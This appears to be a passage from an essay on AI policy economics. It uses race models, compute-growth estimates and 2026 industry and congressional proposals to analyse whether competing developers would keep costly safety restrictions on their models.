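A developer that restricts its systems gives up some capability, even if it uses the restricted systems only for the riskiest tasks, and its rivals may choose not to restrict theirs. Whether the developer keeps the restriction then depends on how far it falls behind, how much of the harm from a disaster would fall on it, and whether anyone can make its rivals accept the same restriction.

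### Paying the safety tax or reducing it

According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the safety tax. One is to persuade individual developers to accept the tax, or help groups of them coordinate to accept it. The other is to reduce the tax, either by advancing existing methods that are easier to align or by making other methods easier to align. LipNeXt reduced the tax by removing most of the extra computation that Lipschitz networks had needed.

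The tax can change as systems become more capable. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, and using them now adds almost no overhead. Computer security has no such solution, because new software keeps introducing vulnerabilities. Many problems are probably in between, with a tax that rises to a peak while researchers look for a solution and then falls to a low permanent level. Developers would then have to cooperate mainly around the peak, which is much easier than permanent restraint.

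### A race between performance and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who compete to build a dangerous technology. The model works as follows:

1. Each developer buys compute at a set price and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s).
2. Performance is p = B·X_p^β, where B and β describe how well compute turns into performance.
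3. Safety is s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ), where s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. If s is 9, the developer has a 90 percent chance of not causing one.
4. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance.
5. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a cost d.

The number θ represents the safety tax. When θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer spends more on safety. When θ is negative, better performance makes a system safer.

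A computer program adjusts each developer's spending to the others' until nobody gains by changing, which is a Nash equilibrium. With identical developers, a higher price of compute makes the outcome safer if and only if the safety tax is steep enough that θ is greater than α/β, because doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues use the example of α and β both at 0.5, where the threshold is θ = 1. If the chance of safety starts at 90 percent, doubling the compute lowers it to 86 percent when θ is 2 and raises it to about 91 percent when θ is 0.5.

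A large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk of disaster as close to zero as desired, because its rivals practically can't compete and it can focus on safety. But a modest subsidy to the developer that fears disaster more can raise the risk by pushing its rival to cut corners. In many of the cases tested, it was safer to subsidise the less worried developer. These findings are patterns from solving the model at many parameter settings, and they have not been proved to hold in general. The result about large subsidies also assumes that the prize is fixed, so that a developer with no serious rival gains nothing from moving faster.

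### How large a multiplier would a developer accept?

In this model, developers buy safety, whereas a hard restriction reduces the performance they get from a given amount of compute. The model still gives a way to estimate how large a reduction a developer would tolerate. If β is 0.5, a compute multiplier of M divides performance by √M. Against an otherwise equal rival, the restricted developer's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 1/(1 + √M), which is 9 percent when M is 100.

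Suppose that each of two developers has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that the restriction would remove this risk for a developer that adopts it. If neither adopts it, there is an 81 percent chance of no disaster, so each developer expects 0.81 × 0.5 − 0.19d. If one adopts it, that developer expects 0.9q − 0.1d, where q is its reduced chance of winning. It gains from the restriction if q is greater than 0.45 − 0.1d. The table gives the largest multiplier that meets this condition for a risk of 10 percent and the equivalent for a risk of 1 percent. Both calculations assume that the developer's compute budget stays the same and the rival doesn't react.

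| Cost of a disaster to the developer (winning = 1) | Largest acceptable multiplier, 10% risk | Largest acceptable multiplier, 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 361 | 1.4 |

For a multiplier of 100, the low end of the estimate for sparse weights, the developer's loss from a disaster would have to be 3.6 times the value of winning if the risk is 10 percent, and 40 times if the risk is 1 percent.

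The developer counts only the harm it bears. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, however many other people a disaster hurts, so a purely commercial developer probably belongs near the top of the table. Its managers may care about surviving, or about other people, which would move it down. The developer's estimate of the risk matters just as much. A company that thinks its system is already nearly safe has little reason to accept even a small multiplier.

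Both developers could be better off if both had to keep the restriction. With a multiplier of 100, a 10 percent risk and d = 1, two unrestricted developers each expect 0.215, and two restricted ones each expect 0.5. But a developer that accepts the restriction alone expects about −0.02, while its rival expects 0.72. Each does better without the restriction whatever the other does, so both drop it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises only when the multiplier is large. With a multiplier of 1.2, each developer would keep the restriction without any agreement. Assuming a fixed prize overstates how well two restricted developers do, because it ignores whatever they lose by getting the technology later.

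### A race that the leader wins for certain

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a harsher race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a fixed capability that it can't increase, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that the outcome is safe.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The second-placed team would then cut its safety to almost nothing if that would let it win. To stay ahead, the leader can keep a safety level no higher than its lead, so a lead of 0.2 gives a 20 percent chance of a safe outcome. If the teams mind losing only half as much, the leader can keep twice the safety level, because the second team no longer gains by winning with so little safety.

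In this model, the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Later work by Emery-Xu and others, summarised by Jensen and colleagues, found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in highly competitive races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. The models give different results because they are based on different assumptions about how much a small advantage is worth, which nobody has measured for AI. If a slightly better system takes most of the market, Armstrong's model is closer to the truth and developers are less likely to keep restrictions.

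### From a compute multiplier to a delay

Leads in AI are usually described in months, so the effect of a restriction can be expressed as a delay. *Effective compute* is the amount of compute used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. If effective compute at the frontier grows g-fold a year, a developer whose restriction multiplies the compute it needs by M is log M / log g years behind an unrestricted developer with the same resources. For example, if g is 10 and M is 100, the developer is two years behind.

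A g of about 10 is reasonable for the years up to 2025. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), implies that training compute was growing 5.3-fold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. Together, these gains are about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Multiplying this by the growth in compute gives a g of about 10 (5.3 × 1.9).

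The estimate would be lower if training compute grew only as fast as the supply of chips. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would make g about 6. That growth may be slowing, since *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

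More recent evidence suggests a much higher figure. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss (log-perplexity) of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

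Turning this into a value for g requires a scaling exponent. Suppose a year at the new rate takes the loss from 0.856 to 0.70, the exponent is 0.05 and the floor is zero. Effective compute must then have grown by a factor of (0.856/0.70)^20, or about 56. This factor is very sensitive to the assumptions. An exponent of 0.1 would give 7.5, and a floor of 0.3 with the original exponent would give about 700.

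| Compute multiplier | Delay if g = 6 | Delay if g = 10 | Delay if g = 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 months | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 15 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 31 months | 24 months | 14 months |
| 1,000 | 46 months | 36 months | 21 months |

The first row roughly matches the apparent penalty for keeping reasoning in words, based on the one experiment that allows an estimate. The last two rows span the estimated range for sparse weights.

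Measuring the restriction by how much it raises the loss avoids the exponent. A restriction that raised log-perplexity on OpenAI's test by 0.05 would have put a developer 2.3 years behind at the old rate, but would put it about four months behind at the new one.

### Is the faster rate real?

OpenAI's recent rate is a poor guide to the rest of the industry or to OpenAI's own future. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing capacity at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. This fits the conversion above, in which OpenAI's effective pretraining compute grew only about 1.7-fold a year before 2026. A developer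 recovering from a slump improves quickly for a while, but its average rate over the whole period is far lower.

Pretraining loss also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 scored 127 and 149 on a capability index despite having roughly the same loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two such indices show no acceleration matching the one in loss. It also reports that METR estimates the acceleration in loss at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

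On the other side, there are signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy describes a threshold at which overall progress is twice its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already passed this threshold. Doubling the pace squares g, so a g of 10 would become 100, and a multiplier of 100 would mean a delay of one year instead of two.

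None of this makes a restriction less of a handicap. Whatever g is, a developer with a multiplier of 100 needs 100 times as much compute as its rival to build an equally capable system. Faster progress shortens the delay only because each month contains more progress. It does help a developer that is already ahead, because a lead of a given length offsets a larger multiplier. A six-month lead offsets a multiplier of 3.2 when g is 10 and about 7.5 when g is 56.

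The formula also assumes that both developers improve at the same rate, but this assumption fails if their own systems do much of the research. A developer whose restricted system is worse at research would fall further behind each year, even if the multiplier stayed fixed. It could avoid this by using unrestricted systems internally, but many of the risks come from internal use.

### When the multiplier grows

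With a fixed multiplier and a steady g, the delay stays constant, so a developer can plan around it and its customers eventually get every capability. If a restriction lowers the scaling exponent, the delay grows. Lowering the exponent from 0.06 to 0.05 makes the restricted developer advance at five sixths of the unrestricted speed, so it falls another two months behind every year, whatever the value of g. With the exponents measured for LSTMs and transformers, it would fall behind by more than three months a year.

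A restriction can also set a developer back more as training scales up, if it rules out an innovation whose benefit grows with scale. Davidson (2026) discusses such innovations in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an example with made-up numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. With g at 10, a restriction that ruled out this design would put a developer two weeks behind at the smaller scale and seven months behind at the larger one.

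Nobody has measured the restrictions that developers have proposed for safety well enough to say which pattern applies, including the concept bottleneck for which Guide Labs claims a fixed offset. This uncertainty gives a competing company a reason to hesitate, because with a growing multiplier it would fall further behind every year.

### Will buyers pay for a guarantee?

Jensen and colleagues say the safety tax may be small or negative for self-driving cars, because few people would buy one that performed well but wasn't safe. Guide Labs is betting on similar demand by selling access to a readable model. A bank or a hospital might prefer a weaker system that comes with a proof to a stronger one that doesn't, particularly if a single failure could ruin the institution.

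But buyers pay for protection from harms that would fall on them. An unsafe car can injure its own passengers, whereas most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic would have no contract with the developer. Buyers also need to know whether an advertised guarantee is real, and few have the expertise to judge. So competing developers are likely to keep restrictions that make a product more reliable for its user, and much less likely to keep those meant to protect everyone else.

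### Can a leader afford it?

In both race models, a developer that is well ahead can accept a restriction and still win. The leader in Armstrong's model gives up its whole lead for safety, and a heavily subsidised developer in the other model does much the same.

This is only useful if the leader knows how large its lead is and expects to keep it. Competitors have good reason to hide how well they are doing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A leader that can't see its rivals' progress will probably assume they are close. Even a comfortable lead would rarely be long enough to make up for a multiplier of 100, which amounts to one to two and a half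 years on the figures above.

One advantage of a hard restriction over a policy is that developers can't drop it quickly. A company can switch off an output filter in an afternoon, but removing a limit built into a model's architecture usually means training a new model. However, frontier developers train new models so often that this might delay the removal by only a few months.

### Laws that bind every competitor

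A law could solve the prisoner's dilemma by applying the same restriction to everyone. In the United States, credit law imposes a duty that favours explainable models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau added, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, that the complexity of a lender's algorithm is no excuse for failing to give reasons. The Bureau can withdraw the circular, but only Congress can repeal the duty, because it comes from the act.

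An additive model makes this duty easy to meet. If an applicant falls 30 points short after losing 25 for high debt and 10 for a recent missed payment, the lender can read the main reasons directly from the model. With an opaque model, the lender has to use a separate method to estimate which factors mattered, and the estimate can be wrong.

The law doesn't require readable models, though, and a lender may use an opaque one if it can still give accurate reasons for its decisions. Credit data is also noisy, so readable models lose little accuracy. The example shows that a law can keep a restriction in place for decades when little accuracy is lost, but it is weaker evidence about a restriction that takes 100 times as much compute.

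A US lender's main rivals are under the same law, but AI developers also compete across borders. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete each other. A national law would restrict every developer in a country equally, but they would all trail an unrestricted foreign rival by the delay shown in the table.

### Commitments and proposals in 2026

The public debate in 2026 was about how fast AI should advance and how capable it should become. The proposals below show how competing developers treat commitments that require them to give something up, though none of the proposals would limit a model's hypothesis class.

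In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, although it had made safety central to its reputation. A promise to stop alone is the clearest case of a developer accepting a competitive disadvantage that its rivals don't, and Anthropic no longer wanted to be bound by one. The Center for AI Safety's organisers cited this decision in a November statement calling Anthropic unsafe, which The Next Web covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

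By the end of the year, leaders of the same companies were asking for limits on everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. With g at 10, losing 60 to 90 days is equivalent to a compute multiplier of about 1.5 to 1.8. That loss is significant if it recurs with each generation, but it is tiny compared with the estimate for sparse weights, and it would not put any company at a disadvantage to others under the same law.

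OpenAI's proposal concerns capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's central idea, that developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called on 30 November for labs to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

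A limit of this kind would make hard restrictions easier to keep. Suppose every developer must stop at a certain loss until the milestone is met, and one of them has a multiplier of 10. If g is 10, that developer reaches the limit a year after the others. If the others are still waiting there, it has lost nothing permanently. The limit wouldn't help a system whose restriction keeps it from reaching the limit at all.

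Measurement is an obstacle. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica's summary of the reply says that a cap on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that labs could use the wait to find better ways to train. A developer might even use reinforcement learning to move a model's reasoning out of words without changing its pretraining loss.

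Davidmanheim raises a more basic difficulty, which is that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If the total loss on a passage is 900 nats, a model that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, and one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, but developers who disagree about how to measure loss are far from being able to verify a restriction on each other's architectures.

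*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

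Liability may matter most for whether developers keep hard restrictions, even though liability rules don't mention them. In the race model, liability raises d, the part of a disaster's cost that the developer bears. At a 10 percent risk, raising d from 1 to 2 increases the largest acceptable multiplier from 3.4 to 9. Liability would also leave each developer free to find the cheapest restriction that works. But a company can't pay more than it has, so liability would have the least effect for the largest disasters unless the law also required insurance.

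Developers sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage voluntarily. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and OpenAI published them anyway. The company has also tried to avoid training on the content of its models' reasoning, though no law requires this. These sacrifices are small, however, and the larger ones that developers proposed in 2026 all depend on their rivals making them too. Developers could plausibly keep a restriction voluntarily if it multiplied compute by 1.2, but one that multiplied it by 100 would need a law, and probably an international agreement, that nobody has yet drafted.
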